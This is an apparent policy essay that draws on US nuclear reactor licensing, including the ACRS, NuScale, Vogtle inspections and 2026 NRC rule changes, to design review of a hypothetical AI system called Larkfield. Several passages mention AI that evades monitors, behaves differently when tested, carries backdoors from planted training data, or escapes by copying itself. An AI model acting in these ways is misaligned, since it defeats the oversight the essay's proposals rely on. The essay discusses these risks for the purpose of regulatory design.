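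The AEC had a reason to be optimistic. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1997) explains that the agency had to protect the public from civilian nuclear power while also encouraging private industry to expand it. The letter was awkward for the agency's efforts to encourage industry.

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, objected to both the secrecy and the permit. In September 1957 Congress established the ACRS in statute and made its reports public, in the same law that limited the industry's liability for accidents.

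Three labor unions, including the United Auto Workers, challenged the permit. A federal appeals court set it aside in 1960, but the Supreme Court restored it in June 1961 by seven votes to two. The majority held that the AEC could wait until the operating license to make its definitive safety finding, and that the company was building at its own risk. Justice William O. Douglas, in a dissent joined by Justice Hugo Black, argued that once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be responsible for a costly plant that can't be used.

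### What happened to Fermi 1

By October 1962 the committee had dropped its reservations, citing "the considerable body of data" gathered since 1956. Fast reactors had been running in Britain and the Soviet Union, and the one in Idaho had operated with two new cores. The committee supported running Fermi 1 at up to 1 megawatt of heat, 0.5% of the planned full power, and expected this stage to supply the information needed to raise the power further.

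On October 5, 1966, a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of sodium into part of Fermi 1's core, and fuel in two assemblies melted. The operators shut the reactor down, and no dangerous amount of radioactivity reached the public. The zirconium came from a lining that the designers had added late to the bottom of the reactor vessel as a precaution against melted fuel. The reactor ran again in 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

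The committee objected in 1956 because information was missing, and it withdrew its objection when the information arrived. The AEC had gambled that research would catch up with construction, and by 1962 it largely had. The later accident was caused by a piece of metal that had played no part in the dispute, so it did not prove the committee right, although people often tell the story that way.

The case for publishing such letters holds regardless of who was right. In 1956 the AEC was asking people near Detroit to accept a risk that depended on the results of future research, and they could not judge that risk because the AEC had withheld the best available account of the unknowns.

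The same bet would be worse for Larkfield because its system could become dangerous during training, before the missing information was available, whereas Fermi 1 had no fuel while the research continued.

### Water without boron

NuScale's review is a modern example of what the committee can find. The reactor's cooling water contains dissolved boron, which helps restrain the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. After some accidents, part of the water boils. The steam leaves the boron behind, condenses on cooler metal and collects as nearly pure water. If enough of this water flowed back into the core at once, the chain reaction could restart and might damage the fuel.

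The committee raised this problem in March 2020, three months after the staff issued its advanced safety evaluation. NuScale changed the design in response. Among other changes, it added small holes to the riser, the central passage that carries hot water up from the core, so that water containing boron could mix with the diluted water outside. This redesign appears to be the late design change that delayed the committee's final review by five weeks.

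In July the committee supported certification but warned that operators could still push diluted water into the core by mistake while recovering from an accident. Changing the reactor could not remove that danger entirely, because it also depends on the procedures a plant's owner will write and how well the crew follows them.

The committee's method probably helped it find the problem. The NRC had divided NuScale's application among specialist branches, but boron dilution involves chemistry, water flow and core physics. For its last round of review, the committee chose several subjects that cut across the application's chapters and followed each one through the whole design. It had too few people and too little time to repeat the staff's work.

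Larkfield's application would have similar interactions between chapters. One team might show that the monitor catches deception, and another that a new reward makes the system finish long tasks more often. Both results could be correct even if the new reward also taught the system to avoid whatever the monitor detects. A reviewer assigned to only one of these chapters could easily miss this.

### The November 2026 rule

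On November 17, 2026, the NRC published a rule that narrows the committee's work, carrying out part of Executive Order 14300, which told the agency to reduce the committee to the minimum the law requires. Some of this narrowing had already happened. In 2025 the committee announced that it would concentrate on new and important issues at its July meeting, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Experts Meet, Ditch the Dull Reviews* (2025). The NRC's *Constellation Energy Generation, LLC; Clinton Power Station, Unit 1; Exemption* also let one plant's license renewal skip the committee's review.

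The investment analyst Gayed (2026) describes and welcomes the changes in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*. The committee's reports may cover only reactor equipment that matters for safety and "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. Physical security, off-site emergency planning and routine radiation protection are outside its scope. The committee also needs the commissioners' approval to start a general study of its own. Previously it could start one without approval, and the commissioners had to respond within 90 days if it recommended a new rule.

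The rule also ends the committee's compulsory review of design certification renewals and of license renewals, which let old plants run for another 20 years. It deletes the requirement in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (1995) that the NRC refer every license renewal application to the committee. The commissioners can still ask for the committee's advice on an unusual case.

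The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that the reform puts the committee's expertise "where it matters most" and helps the agency make timely decisions. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also supports the rule and calls it "reflective of our mission", according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Gayed adds that the committee had become a second regulator, rechecking work the NRC's full-time staff had already finished.

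The savings from renewals look small. Gayed reports that skipping the committee saves 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel for each of 85 expected renewals. That is about two weeks of one person's time per plant, or some 7,400 hours in all. The hours understate the benefit to a company, which may otherwise wait months for a place on the committee's calendar. But the largest cut is to the committee's most forward-looking work, its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research. Ending those saves 73,100 hours, about ten times as many as the renewals.

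Critics have objected to the procedure as well as the content. The NRC issued the change as a direct final rule, which takes effect automatically unless somebody submits a significant adverse comment. The NRC's *Direct Final Rule* lists typical uses of this procedure, such as updating the list of approved spent fuel containers and requiring new versions of NRC forms. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) objects that the procedure gives the change less scrutiny than a normal rulemaking, and suggests watching what review capacity is lost. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had already published a letter to Nieh in September with questions about whether the NRC had evaluated the combined effect of its reforms on independent oversight, and what part the ACRS had played in 27 rulemakings under the executive order.

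Comments close on December 17. If the NRC receives no significant adverse comment, the rule takes effect on February 1, 2027. If it receives one, it must withdraw the rule, or the part the comment concerns, and can proceed with an ordinary proposal that it published alongside. In January the NRC (2026) withdrew part of another direct final rule, and it did the same with the AP1000 renewal rule in December.

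The change to license renewals is fairly easy to defend, since the staff has handled many of them and the plants have decades of operating records. The committee would still have caught the boron problem under the new scope, because it concerned the safety of a new design. The limit on self-started studies is harder to justify. Section 29 requires the committee to advise on the hazards of existing reactors and does not require a referral first. No one can be sure that an issue is unremarkable before examining it. A piece of lining in Fermi 1 would have seemed unremarkable to most people before the October 1966 accident.

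### A committee for AI

An AI regulator would have at least as much reason as the AEC had to withhold an awkward letter, especially if its government hoped to gain an advantage from lifting the ban. So a statute should establish the committee and give it its own budget and staff, and the regulator should have no power to abolish it or to approve training before the committee reports.

Publication would need a stricter rule than the reactor committee has. Larkfield could claim that nearly everything about its system was a trade secret, and some details, such as a working method for evading monitors, really would be dangerous to publish. The law could let the regulator withhold technical details while requiring it to publish the committee's conclusion, its reasons in general terms, and any dissent. Larkfield should not be able to veto what is published. Anthropic kept a veto over METR's review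 of its *Risk Report*, and although it made no redactions, a committee would find it hard to criticize an applicant if it needed the applicant's permission.

Freedom to choose topics matters more for AI than for reactors, because nobody has a settled list of what can go wrong with AI. A scope like the one in the November rule would be a bad fit because it excludes physical security. That exclusion is reasonable for a committee of reactor engineers, but if thieves copied Larkfield's trained system, they could run it without any of the safeguards the committee had reviewed. The committee should also be able to study AI systems below the ban's limit without waiting for an application, since early signs of trouble would appear there. To stop the regulator from ignoring these studies, the law could copy the old 90-day deadline for a reply.

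The reactor committee's part-time members meet every few weeks, which is often enough for a design review that lasts years but not for reviewing the results at every pause in a training run. An AI committee would have to agree beforehand on which results would stop the run, and keep a few full-time members on call to judge anything unexpected.

The method of appointment is the feature least worth copying, because the NRC's commissioners choose the people who advise them. Halnon's support for the November rule may be sincere and well founded, but the same commissioners decide who serves another term. For AI, a national science academy could nominate candidates, and legislators from more than one party could choose among them. Members could serve single terms that last longer than the review of an application.

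### Who could serve

The harder problem is that there may not be people who understand advanced AI well enough to challenge Larkfield's engineers and are also independent of Larkfield.

The reactor committee handles conflicts of interest case by case. Its 1962 letter on Fermi 1 records that Henry Newson took no part, and its letter of December 1969 records the same of Harold Etherington. This works when one or two members have to step aside. Nuclear engineers can train in universities, national laboratories, the Navy and dozens of utilities, so plenty of others remain.

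Experience with the most capable AI systems is concentrated in a few companies, because only they have the computers and the models. Suppose 5 of the committee's 15 members once worked for Larkfield and another 5 for its competitors. If the first 5 step aside, half of the remaining members have ties to companies that might prefer that Larkfield be denied certification. If all 10 step aside, the committee loses most of its members who have trained a large model.

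After several years of a ban, fewer experts would earn a salary from building such systems, so independent reviewers would be easier to find. But the experts' knowledge would be out of date, and many would own shares that would rise in value if the ban ended. The law could require committee members to sell those shares and forbid them to work for an applicant for some years after they leave. The government would then have to pay members far more than a daily fee, or the best candidates would decline.

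A regulator could also train its own experts. A 1977 law provides for two-year fellowships for engineers and scientists to work on particular tasks for the ACRS. A version for AI could recruit people from computer security, statistics and accident investigation and give them legal models to take apart. Computer security would be a good source because its practitioners are used to opponents who adapt. The fellows would learn how models behave without first learning to think like a developer. They would still know less than Larkfield's staff, but the ACRS found the boron problem in NuScale's reactor without knowing more about the reactor than NuScale did.

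### More than one school of thought

Members of an AI review committee could have no financial ties and still share an outlook that decides the result. AI experts disagree about catastrophic risk to a degree unmatched on the reactor committee. Geoffrey Irving's estimate, for example, is thousands of times higher than Yann LeCun's. In 1956, ACRS members could name the experiments that would settle their doubts about Fermi 1, and by 1962 other people had done them. There is no agreed set of experiments that would reconcile LeCun's and Irving's estimates.

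Whoever appoints the committee could therefore determine its verdict without breaking any conflict-of-interest rule. The criteria for choosing experts would also affect the committee's opinions. Selecting for hands-on experience would favor people who think advanced AI is manageable, because they are more likely to have built it, while selecting for expertise in catastrophic risk would favor people who think it could kill everyone, because they are more likely to have spent years studying how that could happen.

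Besides being fairer, a varied membership is more likely to catch serious flaws. Suppose an application contains a serious flaw, and each of 15 members has a 10 percent chance of noticing it. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them notices is about 79 percent (1 − 0.9^15). If they all studied the same methods and look in the same places, the probability could be little better than a single member's 10 percent, because they would tend to miss the same flaws, just as two diesel generators that share a fuel supply can fail together.

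The committee would be more useful for finding flaws than for producing agreement. Its letters could list each unresolved problem, which members considered it serious, and what evidence would satisfy them. A member who believes that no such system can ever be safe might be excellent at finding flaws, and so might one who thinks the whole danger is imaginary and wants to test the company's figures. Their votes on approval would tell the regulator almost nothing, because neither vote would depend on what the application contained. One way to identify such members is to ask everyone on the committee, before they see the application, to write down what would change their minds. Anyone who could not answer might serve as an adviser without a vote.

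Under this arrangement, a government could not use the committee to supply the "broad scientific consensus" in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, because fifteen people cannot establish what a whole field believes, especially when they were picked to disagree. If they still reached the same conclusion about Larkfield's system, that would be strong evidence about that system, but not about every system the ban covers.

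No member of an AI committee would have worked with a system like Larkfield's unless an exempt laboratory had built one. The ACRS had similarly little experience with fast reactors in 1956, and its most useful advice to the AEC was that it did not have enough information. An AI committee might have to give that answer to several applicants in a row, and its members would need enough job security to keep giving it.

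## Public comment, hearings and the final vote

After the staff and the ACRS have reported, the public can comment. Because a certification is a rule, the Code of Federal Regulations requires only an opportunity for written comments, not a trial-like hearing. The commissioners may also choose to hold a legislative hearing, which resembles a session of a congressional committee. Witnesses make statements and answer officials' questions, but opponents do not cross-examine them.

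Trial-type hearings come later, if at all, when a company applies to build a reactor at a particular site. By then the certification has settled most design questions, so the comment period is the public's main chance to challenge the design.

### What nine comments changed

On July 1, 2021, the NRC proposed a rule to certify NuScale's design. It accepted comments for 105 days and received nine submissions: four from private citizens, two from industry organizations, two from science advocacy groups and one from a labor union. Six supported the rule, one opposed it, and two only asked questions.

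A commenter pointed out a drafting mistake in the proposed rule. The NRC had agreed that NuScale need not design its containment for a leak test of the whole vessel, but the rule did not exempt future owners from performing that test. The NRC added the exemption without inviting further comment because it had already asked for views on whether the test was necessary. The correction removed a legal problem for future owners but did not change the reactor. The important design changes had come earlier, from NuScale's own testing and the ACRS's concern about boron.

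A more searching objection came from inside the NRC. In September 2020 an employee used the agency's formal dissent procedure, called a differing professional opinion, to question how well the reactor building would withstand a strong earthquake. NuScale had averaged the forces on parts of the structure, which can hide a local peak. A review panel found the design acceptable, and the dissenter appealed. In February 2022 the NRC's top staff official ordered the reviewers to document their evaluation of the averaging. They kept their conclusion, but in May they added the missing explanation to the public record. An AI regulator should copy this procedure, since its staff would see far more of Larkfield's application than any outsider.

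A proposal to approve Larkfield's system would attract many more than nine comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received over 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. AI can now write millions of plausible comments, each worded differently.

Rulemaking can cope with mass comment campaigns because the agency has to answer significant arguments, however many people make them. One well-supported comment about Larkfield's monitor should count for more than a million form letters. For the same reason, the comments could not show the "strong public buy-in" that the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for. Six of the nine submissions on NuScale's design were favorable, but they don't measure what Americans thought of the reactor.

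### The hearing that nobody has to request

The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing on every application for a construction permit, an early site permit or a combined license, even if nobody objects. The 1957 law that gave the ACRS its statutory protection also added this requirement, because Congress worried about secrecy at an agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) notes that the act does not define "hearing". The NRC has therefore been free to change the format.

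For decades the NRC used the hearing to check the staff's finished review. A licensing board, or in later years the commissioners, considered whether the staff had done enough work to support its conclusions. The public could read the documents but not take part.

The NRC abandoned that check in April 2026, when it issued a rule that removed the requirement for whoever presided over a hearing to make environmental findings (NRC, 2026). The rule also deleted wording that tied issuing a license to holding a hearing. The requirement for environmental findings dated from a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, in which a federal appeals court held that the AEC could not exclude environmental issues from hearings that covered safety. The NRC reads that decision as requiring only equal treatment of the two, so it considers environmental findings unnecessary when a hearing produces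 no safety findings.

In June, the policy statement went further and made the mandatory hearing a public meeting, run by the staff near the proposed site about 30 days after the NRC accepts an application. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) describes a comment session of up to three hours, with up to five minutes for each speaker, and two more weeks for written comments. A three-hour session would fit 36 speakers if each used the full five minutes. Bills in both houses of Congress would abolish the mandatory hearing.

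The NRC argues that residents can now speak early enough to influence the review, and that a second check on the staff's work is unnecessary. The Pennsylvania citizens' group TMIA objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* that the hearing now produces no findings and takes place before the safety review exists. TMIA has the stronger argument, because early public meetings are useful but the NRC could have added one and kept the later check. The NRC also cited the ACRS as a reason the check was unnecessary, then narrowed the ACRS's work five months later.

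Even if the NRC is right about reactors, its reasons don't apply to AI. It cites a mature industry with 94 operating reactors, nearly 70 years of regulatory experience, and the separation of promoting nuclear power from regulating it. It contrasts these with the late 1950s, when both the industry and its regulator were new and unproven. Larkfield's regulator and the industry it oversees would also be new and unproven, so the regulator would need someone outside the review team to examine the finished review before training begins.

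### How an outsider contests a license

Someone who opposes an application can request a contested hearing. They must have standing, which means showing that the project could harm their own interests. NRC boards have long presumed standing for anyone who lives within 50 miles of a proposed power reactor. The person must also submit an admissible contention, which is a specific objection to the application that is backed by facts or expert opinion and could affect the outcome. General opposition to nuclear power does not qualify. A licensing board, usually made up of a lawyer and two technical experts, then decides the dispute.

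The NRC has also just adopted a rule to speed up contested hearings. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the rule creates three tracks and aims to finish most cases in about a year. A hearing will start as soon as practicable after a board admits a contention, rather than generally waiting for the staff to complete its technical review, as before.

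The proposal behind that rule, the NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), also called for organizations and local governments to be represented by a lawyer, although individuals could still represent themselves. The NRC justified this by citing filings from non-lawyers that ignored its procedures or failed to state a clear claim. Under the proposal, boards would generally extend deadlines only for extraordinary events, such as illness or severe weather. Outsiders could still raise new contentions when new information appeared, but after a set date they would have to meet a stricter standard for reopening the record.

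Early deadlines favor objections to problems that are already visible in the original application. NuScale weakened its claim about its steam generators in 2019, more than two years after the NRC accepted the application, and the staff noticed the resulting gap even later. In a licensing case, the first round of hearings would be long over by then. An AI application would produce even more late information, because each pause in training would bring new test results. Larkfield's regulator should therefore reopen the period for objections at every pause.

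### Whether hearings make reactors safer

The strongest evidence for hearings comes from a dispute over emergency cooling. In the early 1970s, outsiders in several licensing cases argued that nobody had shown that a reactor's emergency cooling would work after a large pipe broke. The AEC moved the question into one national hearing, which opened in January 1972 and took up 125 days. Opponents cross-examined the witnesses, and some scientists from the AEC's own laboratories turned out to share their doubts. The AEC then tightened several rules, including the temperature limit for the fuel's metal tubes in such an accident, which it lowered from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

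That hearing was part of a rulemaking, as design certification is. An agency can therefore allow cross-examination in a rulemaking when a technical question warrants it, even though the law does not require it.

Outsiders have also exposed problems at individual plants. In January 1984 a licensing board refused an operating license for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois, because local groups had persuaded it that the owner had not properly supervised its contractors' quality checks. The board approved the license later that year, after examining the results of a large reinspection program. In a 1974 decision, the AEC's own appeal board wrote that outsiders had first raised many of the substantial safety and environmental issues that came before it.

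The case against hearings is that they take time and money, and outsiders rarely win. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) argues that hearings have sometimes led to long litigation over issues that matter little for health, safety or the environment. The NRC expected its changes to save $51.7 million over five years. Some of the outsiders' few victories had nothing to do with safety, such as a 2012 ruling against a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs because a foreign company owned the applicant. Boards can also admit people who lack standing, but the NRC found only two such cases since 2004. Admitting them made no difference in one case, and the commissioners overturned the board's decision in the other.

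Counting victories probably understates what hearings achieve, since a company that expects hostile questions has a reason to fix weak points beforehand. Hearings are also not to blame for every delay. Morgan Lewis notes that many of the early ones dragged on for years for a variety of reasons, including major revisions to the applications. The sources on both sides have interests, since the appeal board's members earned their living from hearings and Orrick advises companies that have to go through them. Settling the question would require comparing similar plants that did and did not face a contested hearing, and nobody seems to have done that.

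In the emergency cooling dispute, the opponents had technical help from the Union of Concerned Scientists, concentrated on one question that the agency had neglected, and could question the government's own experts under oath. The dispute suggests that a hearing is worth the trouble under these conditions, which an AI regulator could deliberately reproduce. The regulator could pick the two or three claims on which Larkfield's safety case most depends, such as the claim that the monitor would catch deception, and hold a hearing with cross-examination on those alone.

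### Eight findings and a vote

The commissioners may certify a design only if they make eight findings. Each one has a rough counterpart for Larkfield.

| What the commissioners must find | Counterpart for Larkfield |
|---|---|
| The application meets the standards of the act and the NRC's rules | The application meets standards that the regulator published beforehand |
| The NRC has notified any other agencies it needed to notify | Security agencies and affected governments know about the plan |
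| There is reasonable assurance that the design conforms with the act and the rules | There is reasonable assurance that the training plan and safeguards conform with the law |
| The applicant is technically qualified | Larkfield's staff can run the safeguards as well as train the model |
| The ITAAC are necessary and sufficient to show that a finished plant matches the design | The proposed tests could reveal that the trained system differs from the application |
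| Certification would not be "inimical" to national security or public health and safety | The same, with a definition of "public" that includes people abroad |
| The NRC has made its required environmental findings | The regulator has assessed effects beyond accidents, such as those on jobs |
| The applicant has implemented its quality assurance program | Larkfield has recorded and checked every change to its data and rewards |

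A design must satisfy all eight of these to qualify. For AI, the fifth would be the hardest to make honestly, because a system that recognizes it is being tested may pass whatever its aims.

The commissioners decide by majority. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one political party. The NRC publishes their written votes, so anyone can see who disagreed and why. But three members are enough for a quorum, so two commissioners can decide a matter when seats are vacant. For an AI system that might endanger everyone, the law could require at least three or four votes in favor, regardless of vacancies.

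### Who has to prove what

The applicant bears the burden of proof throughout. If its evidence falls short, the commissioners cannot make the required findings, even if nobody has proved that the reactor is dangerous. In a contested hearing, outsiders must offer enough support for a contention to get it admitted, and then the applicant must prove its case.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is limited, as it would be for Larkfield. The reviewers might be unable to tell whether the monitor would catch a system more capable than any they have tested. That uncertainty would lead to a refusal if Larkfield had to prove safety, but to an approval if the government had to prove danger.

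A confidential draft AI bill that Anthropic had circulated in the US Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, would put the burden of proof on the government. According to The Next Web's report on the backlash from safety advocates, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That test could hardly ever stop a training run, because a system that does not yet exist poses no imminent risk, and by the time there was evidence of one, the system would already be running.

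The draft was written for a country where building advanced AI is legal. There, a heavy burden of proof on the government protects companies from arbitrary or political refusals, and most models do not threaten a catastrophe. After a ban, legislators have already judged the whole class of systems too dangerous to build. Larkfield is asking for an exception, so it is reasonable to expect the company to justify it.

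The US Constitution might limit the law. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model, but not its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A developer could argue that an approval requirement is a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept the requirement anyway because its procedures would protect the developer. They are less confident about a law that classified AI research as secret, since the government might have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. That standard is close to the one in Anthropic's draft. A regulator would therefore find it easier to defend in court controls on what Larkfield trains than controls on what its researchers publish.

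After the commissioners vote, opponents can ask a federal appeals court to review a certification rule. Judges check whether the agency followed the law, answered the important comments and explained its decision, but they do not redo the engineering analysis. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that courts should be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Nearly every important question about Larkfield's system would require that kind of prediction. A court would therefore probably notice if the regulator ignored a serious objection, but not if it answered the objection carefully and got the answer wrong.

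Judicial review still gives the agency a reason to explain its decisions in writing, which may be the most useful part of the procedure for AI. The NRC protects an applicant's trade secrets during certification but must publish the certification itself. Larkfield's regulator could follow the same rule and publish the conditions of approval, the reasons for each finding, and a reply to every substantial objection. If the system later behaved unexpectedly, investigators could then find the assumption that had failed.

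### Who counts as affected

Regulators can identify the people most at risk from a reactor by where they live, because the dose from an accident generally falls with distance. The presumption that people living within 50 miles have standing to seek a hearing is therefore a sensible approximation.

A general autonomous AI system has no such map. If Larkfield's system escaped, it could copy itself to computers on another continent within hours, and people there might be no safer than the data center's neighbors. The reactor test, applied literally, would give the wrong people a hearing. Residents near the data center could complain about its noise and demand for water and electricity, but they would find it harder to base a case on the danger that led to the ban, because courts are reluctant to hear complaints about a speculative risk that everyone shares.

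Standing also determines who can go to court. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that Texas could not challenge the NRC's license for a nuclear waste storage site in the state, because Texas had sent the NRC comments but had not become a party to the licensing case. If a state government can be barred from court for this reason, a farmer in Kenya would have little chance of challenging Larkfield's approval.

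The simplest remedy is to admit any objection that is specific and well supported, regardless of who raises it. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that the NRC's March proposal separated the ruling on standing (who may object) from the ruling on whether a contention is admissible. An AI regulator could abolish the first ruling and rely on the second. Anyone in the world could then object, and the rule against vague objections would keep the number manageable. Rulemaking already works somewhat like this, since people abroad may comment on a proposed US rule.

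Most people could not use such a right without help, because they have neither the expertise nor access to Larkfield's confidential files. A publicly funded advocate's office could have both. It would receive the full application, hire its own specialists, and press objections on behalf of people who could not appear. It would need the right to sue the regulator, and Congress would have to draft that right carefully because the Constitution limits who may sue. The office would also need a budget that neither Larkfield nor the regulator could cut.

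None of this would give people abroad a say in the decision itself. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so roughly 96 percent of the people exposed to Larkfield's system could not vote for the president who nominates the regulators or the senators who confirm them. Nuclear power has a milder form of this problem, because fallout crosses borders. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a nuclear power station must notify and consult any neighbor the station could significantly affect, and that neighbor's citizens can comment. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

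Applying that model to AI, with every country consulted as a neighbor, would be a modest improvement. A veto for each government would be much stronger, but any one of them could then keep the ban in place for reasons unrelated to safety, such as fear of a rival's economic advantage. As a middle course, a foreign government's technical objection could suspend the approval until the regulator answered it in writing and independent experts examined the answer. Larkfield would lose some months, and the objecting government would learn exactly what risk the United States proposed to take on its behalf.

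## Checking that what is built matches what was approved

Even when a reactor design has passed every review, a builder can misread a drawing or run two cables too close together. The NRC guards against such errors with inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC), which the commissioners approve along with the design. Under Part 52 (eCFR), a company may not operate its plant until the NRC finds that the plant meets every acceptance criterion in its license.

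### From a design commitment to a tape measure

Most ITAAC come from the design certification, and the rest are specific to the site. Each one starts with a commitment about what the plant will do and ends with a result that an inspector can check.

One item at Vogtle 3, an AP1000, concerns a plate that keeps falling paint flakes away from the screens below it, which the flakes could clog. After a pipe breaks, water collects in the containment and flows back to the core through these screens, which keep out debris. *Completion of ITAAC 2.2.03.08c.vii*, a notice to the NRC from Southern Nuclear, the company that runs Vogtle, gives the item's three parts.

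| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Design commitment | The passive cooling system supplies water and boron to the reactor during the accidents the design must withstand |
| Inspection | Inspect the finished plate above the screens |
| Acceptance criterion | The plate is no more than 1 foot 3 inches above the top of the screens' face, and extends at least 8 feet 3 inches in front and 7 feet to the side |

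An inspector can check with a tape measure whether the plate is the approved size. Nobody on site has to prove that a plate of that size helps protect the core, because the NRC's reviewers accepted that reasoning when they certified the design. If the reasoning was wrong, the plate would not help protect the core even if its size matched the design exactly.

### Vogtle 3 and 4

The NRC issued combined licenses for Vogtle 3 and 4 on February 10, 2012. Unit 3's license had 875 ITAAC, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024). Southern Nuclear found the paperwork excessive and obtained amendments that merged or deleted some of them, leaving 398.

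The company carries out the checks itself and sends the NRC a notice as it completes each item. The NRC reviews every notice but inspects only a sample of the work. According to NRC slides, direct inspection took about 34,400 hours for Unit 3 and 19,100 for Unit 4.

In June 2022, six weeks before Unit 3 received permission to load fuel, the inspectors found that the cables for four valves lacked the required separation. The NRC rated the problem as having very low safety significance.

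Sampling usually catches widespread carelessness but often misses a single defect. If inspectors check 60 of 398 items at random, they have about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one faulty item when 20 are faulty, but only a 15 percent chance when one is. An AI regulator that sampled Larkfield's training data would have the same difficulty finding a few documents that someone had planted to give the system a hidden behavior.

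Southern Nuclear reported on July 29, 2022, that it had completed every item for Unit 3, and the NRC made its finding on August 3. The NRC's notice, *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2022), bases the finding mainly on the company's notices and the staff's inspections. Unit 3 then needed nearly a year of fuel loading and startup tests before it entered commercial operation. The NRC made its finding for Unit 4 on July 28, 2023.

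The NRC concluded that its oversight had not unnecessarily delayed construction. It was judging its own work, but it made the Unit 3 finding in five days, which supports the conclusion at least for the last step.

### When the wording goes wrong

ITAAC are legal requirements, so the company has to satisfy them as written. One required the paint inside the containment to have a density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot, because heavy flakes sink before they reach the screens. When a batch measured 99.88, Southern Nuclear had to write an analysis to justify using it. Another specified nitrogen for a test in which compressed air would have worked as well, and the company needed a license amendment to use air.

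Vague wording caused the opposite problem. Southern Nuclear read an item on controlling access to the plant as a check that the barriers were in place. The NRC had meant the item to show that the barriers worked, and the company eventually tested them. Larkfield could similarly avoid testing a monitor if its approval required only that the monitor be "installed".

The company could not load fuel until it had passed an inspection of the installed protective sheaths on some temperature-sensor cables, but workers cannot install those sensors until the fuel is in the core. This made the inspection impossible, so the NRC amended the requirement. Larkfield's regulator would often face the same problem, because many of the properties it most wants to check do not exist until training produces them.

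Outsiders have little chance to object at this stage. The NRC publishes a notice at least 180 days before the planned fuel loading, and people whose interests the plant may affect have 60 days to request a hearing. They must show that the plant has missed or will miss an acceptance criterion, and that the consequences would undermine adequate protection of the public. They cannot use that hearing to argue that the criterion itself was wrong. This limit is reasonable for plates and cables, but a procedure for AI should allow such arguments, because the most important objection might be that a test cannot reveal what the regulator wants to know.

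### Settled questions and permitted changes

A company would gain little from a certified design if the NRC could reconsider it at every site. Section 52.63 therefore lets the NRC change a certification only through a rulemaking with public comment, on one of seven grounds. Four concern safety or accuracy:

- The design does not comply with the rules that applied when the NRC certified it.
- The change is necessary for adequate protection of the public or national security.
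- The certification contains a material error.
- The change would substantially improve safety, reliability or security, and the improvement justifies the cost.

The NRC may also change a certified design to reduce needless burdens, supply missing design details or make plants more alike. Unless the change is needed for adequate protection, the NRC must consider whether the benefits justify the costs for plants that already have licenses or have applied for them. Changing the certified part of just one plant's design is harder. The NRC must show that the change is necessary for compliance or adequate protection, identify special circumstances, and consider whether they outweigh any safety lost by making that plant different from the others.

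Owners have more freedom to change the design. The AP1000's certification sorts its contents into tiers. Tier 1 contains the most important commitments, including the ITAAC, and an owner needs an exemption to depart from it. Tier 2 contains most of the detail. An owner can change much of it without NRC approval, provided the owner keeps records and the change does not affect Tier 1, the operating limits or certain safety criteria. The NRC marked some Tier 2 details with an asterisk, and changing those requires a license amendment.

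By August 2023 the NRC had completed 195 amendment requests for Vogtle 3 and 4, and 104 of them included an exemption from Tier 1. The total overstates how much the design changed, because some amendments had almost no bearing on safety, such as edits to the bibliography of a document that the NRC had marked in full with an asterisk. But the National Academies attribute part of Vogtle's long delay and cost overrun to significant design changes that became necessary during construction.

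The average amendment review lengthened from 164 days in 2013 to 250 in 2016, before managers set targets. To avoid stopping work, a company could ask the NRC whether it objected to the change going ahead during the review. If the NRC later refused the amendment, the company had to undo the change. An AI developer could undo a change more easily by restoring a saved copy of the earlier model, but that would not undo anything the changed model had already done.

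### Forty years instead of fifteen

Certifications originally lasted 15 years so that operating experience could accumulate before renewal, but that was too short. The NRC certified the AP1000 in 2006 and extended its term by five years in 2021, but the first American unit did not enter service until 2023. AP1000s were already running in China by then, and NRC inspectors had watched startup tests there.

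In July 2025 the NRC published a rule that extended the certification term from 15 years to 40, both for the five certifications then in effect and for future ones. The rule took effect that September. NRC's *Revising the Duration of Design Certifications* (2025) estimates that the change will save the agency and industry $56.7 million. The NRC argues that safety does not suffer, because it can still reopen a certification under section 52.63 or issue an order to a particular plant. It can, but both powers require the NRC to notice a problem and justify acting on it, whereas expiry forces a review even when nobody suspects a problem.

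The review at renewal is also limited, because the NRC generally judges the design by the rules in force when it first issued the certification. Expiry only prevents new applicants from citing the design, and doesn't shut down plants that already use it.

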